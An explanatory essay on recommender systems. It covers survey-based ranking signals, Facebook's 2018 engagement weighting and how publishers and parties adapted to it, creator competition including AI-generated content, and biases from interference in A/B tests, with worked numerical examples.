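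YouTube counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars in a survey. Few viewers respond, so YouTube trains a model to predict how the others would have answered and tests it on answers held out of the training data. The predicted answer can then enter the ranking score with its own weight, just like a predicted click. According to Arab News, YouTube's engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had adopted a metric by that name while still deciding what "quality" meant.

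By the time of the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms present were using such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Even a weak prediction can be useful when it applies to billions of choices.

The wording of a survey question affects the answers. On five-point scales, most people choose four or five, so YouTube once offered options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also try different wordings until they find a harmless-looking question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

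Asking people about their preferences can change their ratings. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed some participants about what they wanted from a feed before asking them to rate several. These participants rated every feed lower than those who were not interviewed, perhaps because they had thought harder about their preferences. A company that compares two versions needs to survey both groups in the same way.

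Satisfaction also differs from quality. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat, so it sometimes overrides survey predictions.

### How a proxy can miss a loss

A platform can combine early signals into a forecast of retention. It looks at past tests that ran for a long time and estimates how early changes in a proxy relate to later changes in retention. For a new test, the true result is:

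change in retention = b × change in proxy + change by other routes

Here b is the relationship estimated from past tests. The forecast uses only the first part, so it fails if a new change affects retention in a way that the proxy doesn't record.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, of whom 60,000 open the app on an average day. In past tests of feed ranking, every 1% rise in sessions during the first two weeks led to a 0.5% rise in daily users a year later. The company now tests a better ranking and, separately, more notifications. Each raises sessions by 2%, so each is forecast to add 1%, or 600 daily users. But over the following year, the extra notifications lead 6,000 people to turn all notifications off, and they then open the app on 45% of days instead of 60%.

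| | Better ranking | More notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the first two weeks | +2% | +2% |
| Forecast change in daily users | +600 | +600 |
| People who turn notifications off | 0 | 6,000 |
| Resulting change in daily users | 0 | −900 |
| Actual change after a year | +600 | −300 |

More data from ranking tests would make the estimate of b more precise but would not correct the error, because those tests did not make people turn notifications off. The company also needs to measure the usage lost when people turn them off. In this example, the extra notifications are worthwhile only if fewer than 4,000 people turn notifications off, since each person who does so reduces the number of daily users by 0.15.

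Eugene Yan's *Push Notifications* warns that unwelcome messages can lead people to disable notifications, which permanently blocks useful ones too. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook now predicts how likely each user is to turn off push notifications, using information such as how long the person has been inactive and how many notifications they have clicked. The prediction gives the company early warning that a user may disable notifications, but users could still drift away in other ways, such as slowly losing the habit of opening the app unprompted.

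Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022) describes a different flaw that Instagram found in predicted clicks. Its older model favoured notifications that people were likely to click, even when those people would have visited anyway. Suppose one user has a 40% chance of clicking, but the notification raises the chance of a visit that day only from 88% to 90%. Another has a 10% chance of clicking, but the notification raises the chance of a visit from 6% to 15%. Ranking by clicks favours the first user, although a notification raises the second user's chance of visiting by more than four times as much. Instagram's engineers therefore began to estimate how much a notification changes the chance of a visit.

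### Asking people whether they will return

Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that several platforms had found a correlation between long-term retention and at least one survey about individual items, but they knew of no clear public evidence of this. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provided public evidence of a correlation with short-term retention. The researchers, all at Meta, asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this".

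The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped. The researchers reweighted the answers to allow for differences between people who responded and those who did not. Other users said whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

The team then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using each person's recent activity, the video's features and other background information was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. Among people with little recorded activity, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

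To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict how any user would answer it for any video. The software raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, and lowered it if the chance was below 38%, with larger reductions for lower chances. It left the score unchanged if the chance was in between, because those predictions were too uncertain.

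In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026%. That is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a plausible range of less than one to nearly six. Other effects were clearer. Skips fell by 0.188% and reports of objectionable content by 1.36%, while likes rose by 0.169%. The results table includes only statistically significant changes, so it does not show how many other metrics had no significant change.

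Another Meta project complicates the finding that only the question about returning helps. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on user surveys increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. The survey asked how well a video matched the person's interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Bakhshi and colleagues had found that almost the same question did not help predict who would return the next day.

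The two results can both be right, because using a single answer to help identify who will return is different from using predicted answers to change everything people see. A regular user may return tomorrow whatever today's video was like, so the answer adds little to the prediction, but months of better-matched videos could still affect whether that person stays. For the same reason, ranking by answers that predict retention well does not necessarily raise retention.

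Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test do not show that users benefit in the longer run. YouTube's watch time was still down after three weeks, so a 14-day test would have ended before it recovered. The question might still have given the right answer early, if viewers of tabloid videos had said they were unlikely to return for more. A company could check this by asking the question in a new test of a change whose long-run effect it already knows.

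In a longer study, Facebook adjusts the ranking of volunteers' feeds over several months in response to their feedback. In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, the researchers describe the study as a collaboration between Meta employees, six universities and several nonprofit organisations. Several months would allow time for a recovery like YouTube's, but volunteers may be unusually willing to shape their feeds. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few per cent of users on most platforms use the ranking controls they already have.

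## From 2018: Publishers and creators change what they make

Experiments that compare groups of readers, including long holdouts, mostly miss how producers respond to a new ranking. Evidence about producers therefore comes mainly from internal company documents, economic models and experiments that randomized producers instead of readers. The best-known documents concern a change Facebook made in 2018.

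### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Posts by friends and family would also take priority over public ones. Mosseri warned publishers and businesses that their pages might lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on their posts. Pages whose posts started conversations between friends would lose less, so page owners could tell what kind of posts to make.

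Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. At the end of January, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already reduced that time by roughly 5%. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive for the changes, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

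Facebook assigned points to interactions and arranged the feed to maximize the total. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

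### The turn to angrier posts

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience, and Peretti wrote that its staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

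Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

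These accounts come from the producers themselves, who had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months, and a political party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its insults. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise.

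Outside data confirm that the feed changed but show less clearly what producers did. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared three changes to the feed, in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and found that the 2018 change had the largest effect on what users saw. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had gained. UPI (2022) reported that people in the United States shared posts by local Republican parties twice as much as posts by local Democratic parties in 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers told Engadget that they could not say what had caused the change without seeing the algorithm.

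A ranking that favours arguments will spread divisive posts further even if nobody writes more of them, so data on shares and views cannot show that producers adapted. The parties' accounts are more direct evidence of that, but there are few of them.

### Facebook's reply and the removal of some weights

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The company's researchers had made a narrower claim in the documents, that parties and publishers were changing their posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

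In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then a Facebook vice president, rejected the newspaper's whole series of articles about the company. He wrote that Facebook did not wilfully ignore inconvenient research, and that some of its researchers' proposals had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. He discussed vaccines and well-being in some detail but did not mention the complaints from BuzzFeed or the political parties.

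One such proposal concerned a part of the score called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which ranked a post higher in a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher because of arguments among people the user had never met. Early tests showed that reducing this part of the score for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

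Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier as a sign that people were getting something worthwhile from their feeds, and it was now prepared to reject a change meant to improve those feeds if the change materially lowered MSI.

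Facebook lowered the weight of the angry emoji in stages, from five times that of a like in 2017 to four times in 2018, one and a half times in 2020 and zero that September, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). In 2017, Facebook said publicly that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". Producers who wanted to know what the ranking favored had to learn it from how their posts performed.

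In a typical week there were 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes. Even if an angry reaction counted five times as much as a like, anger would have contributed only about 3% as much as likes to the total. But Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions much more often on misinformation and abusive political posts, so the extra weight had the most effect on harmful posts. Demoting those posts did not always help, because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion and would have stayed at the top of the feed even with their scores halved.

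After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity did not change. Facebook therefore avoided the early loss that YouTube had accepted when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Some of the improvement may have come from other weights that Facebook changed at about the same time, including those for one-character comments such as ".", which had counted for 15 times as much as a like.

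In August 2021, Facebook also began testing giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the tests in *Political Content in Feeds*, and a later update to their post reported that the change had applied worldwide since July 2022. Stepanov had proposed a similar fix more than a year before the tests began. Facebook relaxed its limits on political content in January 2025.

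### The visibility of news from 2021 to 2024

Reducing the reward for political posts affected news of all kinds. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and the nearly 7.9 billion reactions those posts received between January 2016 and February 2025. They compared these with the pages of 21 restaurant chains, shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies.

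Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by about 78%, a much larger change than in 2018 or 2020, while reactions to the comparison pages rose by 78%. A news post that started with as many reactions as a restaurant's post would have ended with about an eighth as many. Talaga and colleagues used reactions as a proxy for views, which only Facebook can count fully, and checked the proxy against data on views. They found no matching decline in the number of Facebook users, in news consumption generally or on other social networks, so the ranking is the most likely cause.

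Publishers hardly changed how much they posted. The weekly number of posts was almost unrelated to the number of reactions, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. Talaga and colleagues found that posting even increased while reactions were collapsing. An editor who has already paid for an article loses little by putting it on Facebook, so a publisher may keep posting to a shrinking audience for years. Post counts don't show whether the articles themselves changed, which was what BuzzFeed and the political parties had described.

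The evidence conflicts on which publishers lost most. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions fell especially sharply for low-quality outlets, which also gained most when Facebook reversed the policy in 2025. But Social Media Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that views had fallen more for publishers Facebook rated as high quality than for outlets that users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation had risen. The newspaper's figures cover views rather than reactions, and an earlier part of the period. Both accounts could be right if low-quality outlets kept their views at first and lost them later, or if people still saw those outlets' posts but reacted to them less.

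### Why producers crowd together

Economic models show how a ranking that serves each user well today can later leave some users with nothing they want. Suppose 70 of a platform's 100 users want topic A and 30 want topic B. Two creators each choose one topic, and if both choose the same one, they share its audience equally. The table shows the first creator's audience.

| First creator's choice | If the second picks A | If the second picks B |
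|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 15 |

The first creator gets more viewers from A, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both pick A and no one makes videos for the 30 users who want B. The recommender has made no mistake, and better predictions of what those users want would not help them, because there are no videos on B to recommend.

Now suppose the platform gives any creator who serves B a bonus worth more than five extra viewers. If the bonus is six, moving to B is worth 36 viewers and staying is worth 35, so one creator moves. The other stays, because they now have all 70 users who want A. The bonus could be money or exposure. If the platform showed the video on B to six of the users who want A, those six would lose out, but 94 users would get what they want instead of 70.

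The gap depends on how the users are split and how many creators there are. If the users were split 60 to 40, the two creators would choose different topics without a bonus, since 40 is more than half of 60. Adding a third creator to the original example would also close the gap, because 30 viewers from B is more than a third of 70.

A bonus can also be too large. Call topic A calm news and topic B political attacks, and suppose that people who want attacks comment so much that the ranking counts each of them as five viewers. If two creators both make attacks, each gets the equivalent of 75 viewers. Either would get only 70 by returning to calm news, so both keep making attacks. The 70 users who prefer calm news then get nothing, even though no user's tastes have changed. With these numbers, both creators make attacks once a commenter counts for more than 4.7 ordinary viewers.

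Facebook has deliberately used such bonuses, setting very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Merrill and Oremus report that the weight on live video could reach 600. According to an internal document, this led to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. Live videos received the bonus whether or not users lacked anything that the format could supply.

Producers may also leave altogether. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google give an example in *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024). Five of eight users prefer one creator and three prefer another, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users quits. A recommender that gives everyone their favourite sends only three users to the second creator, who then quits. Those three users are left with the first creator, whom they like less.

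But one of the five likes both creators almost equally. Sending that user to the second creator gives each creator four users, so both stay. Suppose everyone gets 0.9 from their favourite, the flexible user gets 0.8 from the second creator, and the second creator's three original users get 0.2 from the first.

| Total value to the eight users | First period | Each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 7.2 | 5.1 |
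| The flexible user goes to the second creator | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The better policy does worse in the first period, so a platform that tested only that period would reject it. It does better later because it keeps a creator who would otherwise have left. In exchange, the flexible user gets a slightly worse recommendation every time, and the first creator loses a viewer. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is the best result depends on how the platform weighs one person's loss against another's.

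Their example also assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and the point at which each creator would leave, that tastes never change, and that nobody can go to a rival platform. Other researchers, including Hron and colleagues and Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt in 2022, have used game theory to study similar competition, in which each producer's best choice depends on what the others do.

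In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier and colleagues point out that a platform usually knows far more about demand than any creator does. A creator sees how their own audience responds, while the platform has data on all its users, including those whom no current video suits. The platform could therefore encourage creators to meet demand they can't see. According to the paper, few if any large recommenders plan across the whole platform in this way.

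### Experiments that gave producers more reach

Whether a bonus works depends on how strongly producers respond to attention. Facebook and Twitter each tested that response by changing the reach of randomly chosen producers.

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the Facebook experiment. The company showed posts from a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than another random 2%, and they posted 0.19% more.

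The response was small for such a large increase in attention, and it varied among producers. The researchers trained a model to predict which producers would respond most, using features such as audience size and past activity. When they split producers by the most important feature, one group increased its posting by 1.5% (margin of error 1.1%) and the other by 0.11% (margin of error 0.17%), so the second group may not have responded at all.

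Facebook then used such a model in its ranking to favour producers who would post more if they got attention, because a slightly worse post today can be worth showing if it leads to another one tomorrow. Suppose a viewer would get a value of 0.9 from a post by someone who will never post again, and 0.6 from a post by someone who will post something equally good tomorrow if this one gets a little attention. If tomorrow's value counts for 80% of today's, the second person's posts are worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 to that viewer, and other viewers can enjoy tomorrow's post too.

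The Twitter experiment was larger and used a stronger boost. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2024), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, studied 4.9 million people who tweeted during two weeks of September 2021. Twitter chose a third of them at random and multiplied the ranking scores of all their tweets by 16. It then removed the boost and measured what they did over the next two weeks, much as Google had used a post-period to measure what people had learned from its ads.

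During the boost, the chosen users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. But the median was 8 in both groups, so a minority received most of the extra attention. Afterwards, boosted users spent about six minutes more on Twitter over two weeks, an increase of 1%. Extra engagement also led people to write more tweets and like more tweets by others, with a larger relative effect on writing.

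Most people responded very little to an additional like, retweet or reply. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one more added 8.4 seconds to the average user's time on Twitter over the following two weeks, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more connections, but to use Twitter less regularly.

Neither result predicts what would happen if a platform boosted everyone. Multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of tweets unchanged, so nobody would gain reach. The boosted users gained because they were only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users and could take places in the feed from everyone else. A platform can shift attention towards the producers who respond to it most, but it cannot give all producers more attention unless users spend more time reading.

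Both experiments also boosted all of a producer's posts equally, so they measured how much more people post when they get more attention, but gave nobody a reason to write differently. Facebook's 2018 change gave more attention to one kind of post than another, and the parties complained about the kind of post they felt pushed to write. The small effects on quantity do not mean that the effect on tone would be small, because a party can write angrier posts without posting more often. To test the effect on tone directly, a platform could give random groups of publishers different weights on comments, tell them so, and compare the tone of their posts over several months.

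### Supply without persuasion

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary without new data, Clementson (2026) argues that research on feeds has focused too much on whether they change readers' minds, a question on which experiments have had mixed results. Clementson describes ranking as a "selection environment" that also rewards some messages over others. People who post learn which messages spread, Clementson writes, and over time this changes the messages available to everyone.

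Clementson is right that an experiment can find no change in readers' beliefs even as the supply of messages changes, because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts. In this invented example, the old ranking treats angry and calm posts alike, and the new ranking makes an angry post twice as likely to appear.

| | Angry share of the feed, old ranking | Angry share of the feed, new ranking | Difference |
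|---|---|---|---|
| Before producers adapt (20% of posts are angry) | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| After producers adapt (40% of posts are angry) | 40% | 57% | 17 points |

Over the period, the angry share of a typical feed rises by 37 percentage points, from 20% to 57%. An experiment that returned some readers to the old ranking at the end of the period would measure only the 17-point difference due to ranking. The other 20 points come from changes in what producers make, which affect both groups equally. If the experiment found no difference in beliefs, it would show only that a 17-point difference had no detectable effect on beliefs during the experiment.

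But we would expect the same null result if producers had not adapted at all. Clementson's argument explains how a change in supply could escape notice, but evidence that one occurred has to come from elsewhere. It is well established that ranking favours some kinds of message. The parties' accounts support the claim that producers notice this and adapt, and the experiments at Facebook and Twitter show that at least some people post more when they get more attention. There is much less evidence that total supply changed. Talaga and colleagues, who compiled the best long record of publishers' posts, counted posts but did not measure their tone. They found that a 78% fall in reactions did not reduce the number of posts.

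The documents from Facebook suggest that a change in supply could matter even if messages persuade no one. If a party changes its policies because some positions do better in the feed, voters face a different choice at the next election. The evidence for this is again what some European parties told Facebook, and Hagey and Horwitz do not name the parties or the policies.

### AI-generated content as new supply

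Since 2022, generative AI has made it possible to produce images, songs and videos at almost no cost per item. The two-topic example shows why this could help users while hurting existing creators. Suppose a human creator needs at least 32 viewers to cover their costs, an AI producer needs none, and users like both kinds of work equally. Two people make videos on topic A and get 35 viewers each. The first AI producer does best by choosing topic B, where it serves 30 previously unserved users. The second does best by joining A, which cuts everyone's share there to 23, so one of the two people gives up. A third AI producer drives out the other person. All 100 users now get the topic they want, but both human creators have gone.

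Measured effects on real platforms fit parts of this story. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, after the company NovelAI launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator had trouble drawing the same character consistently from panel to panel. The researchers used comic artists as a comparison group to estimate what illustrators would have done without the launch.

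Illustrators on Pixiv who did not use AI uploaded 10.1% less than they otherwise would have. Those who linked to commercial sites, such as pages selling subscriptions, uploaded 14.3% less. The drop was also unusually large among the 1% who uploaded most, so studies that follow only prominent artists may overstate the average loss. Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on Pixiv started using AI.

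Competition for attention explains at least part of this. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the launch, and artists cut their uploads more if they drew characters from series, such as Pokémon, that had attracted many AI images. The most exposed artists, unlike less exposed ones, also changed what they made. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI images and drew characters from more series, which made it more likely that at least one would stay free of heavy AI competition.

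Kim and colleagues could observe these changes because the shock affected some producers much more than others. Facebook's change allowed no such comparison because it applied to everyone's feed. The study's 10.1% estimate of the effect on illustrators is too low if comic artists also lost readers to AI, and may be too high if readers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics. Because the ranking did not cause the influx of new images, the study shows how producers react to competition for attention in general.

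On a large marketplace for stock images, AI appears to have displaced human creators and benefited buyers. The marketplace began accepting labeled AI images in December 2022 but barred them from some categories, according to the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). Samuel Goldberg and a co-author, Lam, used this difference between categories to estimate the effects. Stanford's business school, where Goldberg works, reports that the total number of images for sale rose sharply, the number made by people fell dramatically, and customers tended to choose the AI images. Buyers gained from more competition and higher quality.

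On other platforms, most published figures measure how much is uploaded, not how much people see or hear. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the music service Deezer was receiving 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of new uploads. A track that nobody plays takes no listeners from musicians, so the share of uploads is a poor measure of how much they have lost.

Video is even harder to assess. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that specialised services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. They recorded every video on the public feed of OpenAI's Sora app for 54 days, tracked a counter on the website of another service, HeyGen, and added figures published by six more companies. Grok Imagine, a service from one of those six, accounts for about 3.8 billion of the total. Many of these videos may never leave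 their creator's account, and the estimate does not cover how many reach a feed or how recommenders rank them.

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models a platform that can fill its catalogue with human work, AI work or a mixture. In the model, each additional AI work costs almost nothing to make, but how much AI can produce depends on what people create. A platform that drops human creators because AI is cheaper today may therefore reduce what its AI can produce later. This dependence is an assumption of the model, and neither the Pixiv study nor the stock-image study tested it.

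## From 2019: Experiments in which users affect each other

When producers adapt to a new ranking, they change what everyone sees, including people whose feeds still use the old one. This is one of several ways the two groups in an A/B test can affect each other. Researchers at Google, Tencent, ByteDance and Snap have studied how much this distorts results and how to design tests that avoid it.

An A/B test assumes that a person's outcome depends only on which version that person gets, not on what anyone else gets. This is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, which also requires the treatment to be the same for everyone who receives it. Brennan, Lin and colleagues point out in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that recommenders often break this second requirement too, because the same software recommends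 differently depending on its training data.

Before launching a new version, a company wants to know the global treatment effect, which is the difference between the outcome if everyone had the new version and the outcome if everyone had the old one. In a test where some users get the new version and others get the old one, the company observes neither outcome. Recommenders can make the test's result misleading in four ways.

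If a new version of a recommender leads people to post more, their friends in the control group see more posts and may visit more often. If they do, activity rises in both groups, and the difference between the groups understates the new version's effect.

Items compete for the same viewers, so a video that gains a place in someone's feed displaces another, which may belong to the experiment's other group.

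Data from both groups in an experiment usually trains the same model, so the behavior of people with the new version also changes the recommendations for people with the old one.

Producers respond to the average of both versions of the recommender. If few viewers have the new version, producers have little reason to adapt to it. Any change they do make reaches both groups of viewers.

### A gain that disappears at launch

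Suppose a marketplace has 100 sellers, each making 100 sales a week. The company gives half of them a new version that shows their products more prominently. Their sales rise by 10%, but all of the extra sales would otherwise have gone to the other half.

| | Before the test | During the test | After launch to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each treated seller | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Each untreated seller | 100 | 90 | – |
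| All 100 sellers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The test compares 110 with 90 and shows a gain of 22%. Launching to every seller yields no gain, because there are no untreated sellers left to take sales from. A smaller test would also overstate the gain. If only one seller had the new version, the other 99 would each lose about 0.1, and the test would show a gain of 10%.

Assigning buyers instead of sellers to the two versions would avoid this particular error, but some changes apply only to producers. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, wanted to know whether letting creators stream in high definition would increase the time viewers spent on the app. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a viewer who would watch an ordinary video for 15 minutes and an improved one for 20, but leaves after 30 minutes in total.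 The improvement cannot change that total. But if each video has an even chance of being improved, the improved ones collect 16.25 minutes on average and the others 13.75, so a simple comparison would make the feature appear to increase viewing time.

### The Weixin experiment

In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. Creators there pay to promote videos, and the platform wanted to test a new algorithm for choosing which promoted video to show.

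The researchers randomly divided viewers and creators into three equal markets, and viewers could see promoted videos only from creators in their own market. In the first market, half the creators had the new algorithm and half had the old one, as in an ordinary producer-side test. The second market used only the new algorithm and the third only the old one, so the researchers could compare the two versions without having them compete. The experiment ran from 27 May to 3 June 2024 and included about a million videos.

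In the mixed market, videos with the new algorithm got 56% of the showings instead of 50%. Even if every showing had produced the same response, the extra showings would have made those videos appear to do 27% better. Their viewers also differed from the other videos' viewers by 7% to 9% on four characteristics that predict engagement. Dividing each group's results by its actual showings corrects for the extra showings but not for the difference in viewers.

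Zhan and colleagues compared the two designs on three measures of engagement, whose definitions Tencent kept confidential. Both designs found a gain on one measure. The ordinary test showed statistically significant gains on the other two, but the separate markets showed no detectable effect on one of these and a significant loss on the other. A company relying on the ordinary test could therefore have launched an algorithm that reduced one kind of engagement.

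### A benefit that both groups share

Interference can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a new version gives some places in the feed to unfamiliar videos, which reduces its users' viewing time by 1%. The model learns from their responses, and if everyone had the new version, this learning would raise viewing time by 3%, for a net gain of about 2%.

In a test with half the users on each version, the shared model gains half the benefit, which raises viewing by 1.5% in both groups. If viewing starts at 100, it ends at 100.5 for people with the new version and 101.5 for people with the old one. The test shows a loss of 1%, and would show the same loss whatever share of users had the new version.

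Brennan and colleagues call the error from shared training data symbiosis bias. It can also favour a new version, if the old one explores and the new one benefits from the data without taking the losses from exploring. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* argues that in practice the bias often favours the version with the most traffic, which is usually the old one.

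Brennan and colleagues found signs of symbiosis bias in a live test on a recommender with millions of users. Engineers had assigned the versions by country, and the treated countries got a new version that showed more newly published content. During the test, untreated countries that had previously watched much the same content as the treated ones watched more of the newly published content than other untreated countries did. The likely reason is that the shared model learned from the treated countries' responses which new items people liked. This evidence is correlational and, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, not fully rigorous. It also does not show how much the bias changed the test's result.

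To gauge how large the bias can be, they simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users would accept an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. Some of the algorithms compared were extreme, including one that recommended at random, so differences between two versions of a real system would often be smaller.

### Randomising clusters of users

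One remedy is to keep people who affect each other in the same group. Engineers estimate who affects whom from friendships or from how many of the same items people watch. They divide the users into clusters, with as few connections between clusters as possible, and randomly assign each whole cluster to one version or the other. This also works for items that compete. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) grouped similar Airbnb listings and ran an "experiment over experiments" to compare this design with ordinary randomisation.

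In the example of unfamiliar videos, suppose 80% of what the model learns about serving a person comes from other people in the same cluster. The table compares the hypothetical results of a test that gives each version to half the clusters with those of a test that trains a separate model for each group.

| | Viewing with new version | Viewing with old version | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
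| Ordinary A/B test | 100.5 | 101.5 | −1.0% |
| Separate models | 100.5 | 100.0 | +0.5% |
| Clusters | 101.7 | 100.3 | +1.4% |
| Everyone on one version | 102.0 | 100.0 | +2.0% |

Clustering gets closest here because most of the learning stays within clusters. If only 20% did, it would show a loss of 0.4%.

The cost is precision, because people in a cluster resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. Clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by about:

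1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a million users in clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 11 times as large. The test is then about as precise as one that randomizes 91,000 users individually, and its margin of error is 3.3 times as wide. Fewer, larger clusters reduce interference more but widen the margin further. Some platforms have no good clusters. Zhan and colleagues rejected the method for Weixin because its content markets were too interconnected.

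### Training separate models

Engineers can also stop the two versions from learning from each other's users. They assign users to versions individually and, throughout the test, train each version's model only on data from its own users.

In the example, this removes the benefit to the control group, but the new model learns from only half as many people as it would after launch, so the test shows a gain of 0.5% instead of 2%. Unequal groups distort the comparison more. If 1% of users have the new version, its model has a hundredth of the data it would have after a launch, while the old version's model has almost all of its usual data. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which the two groups are the same size and the comparison excludes everyone else and their data. Both models then have too little data, though, and the smaller sample makes the result less precise.

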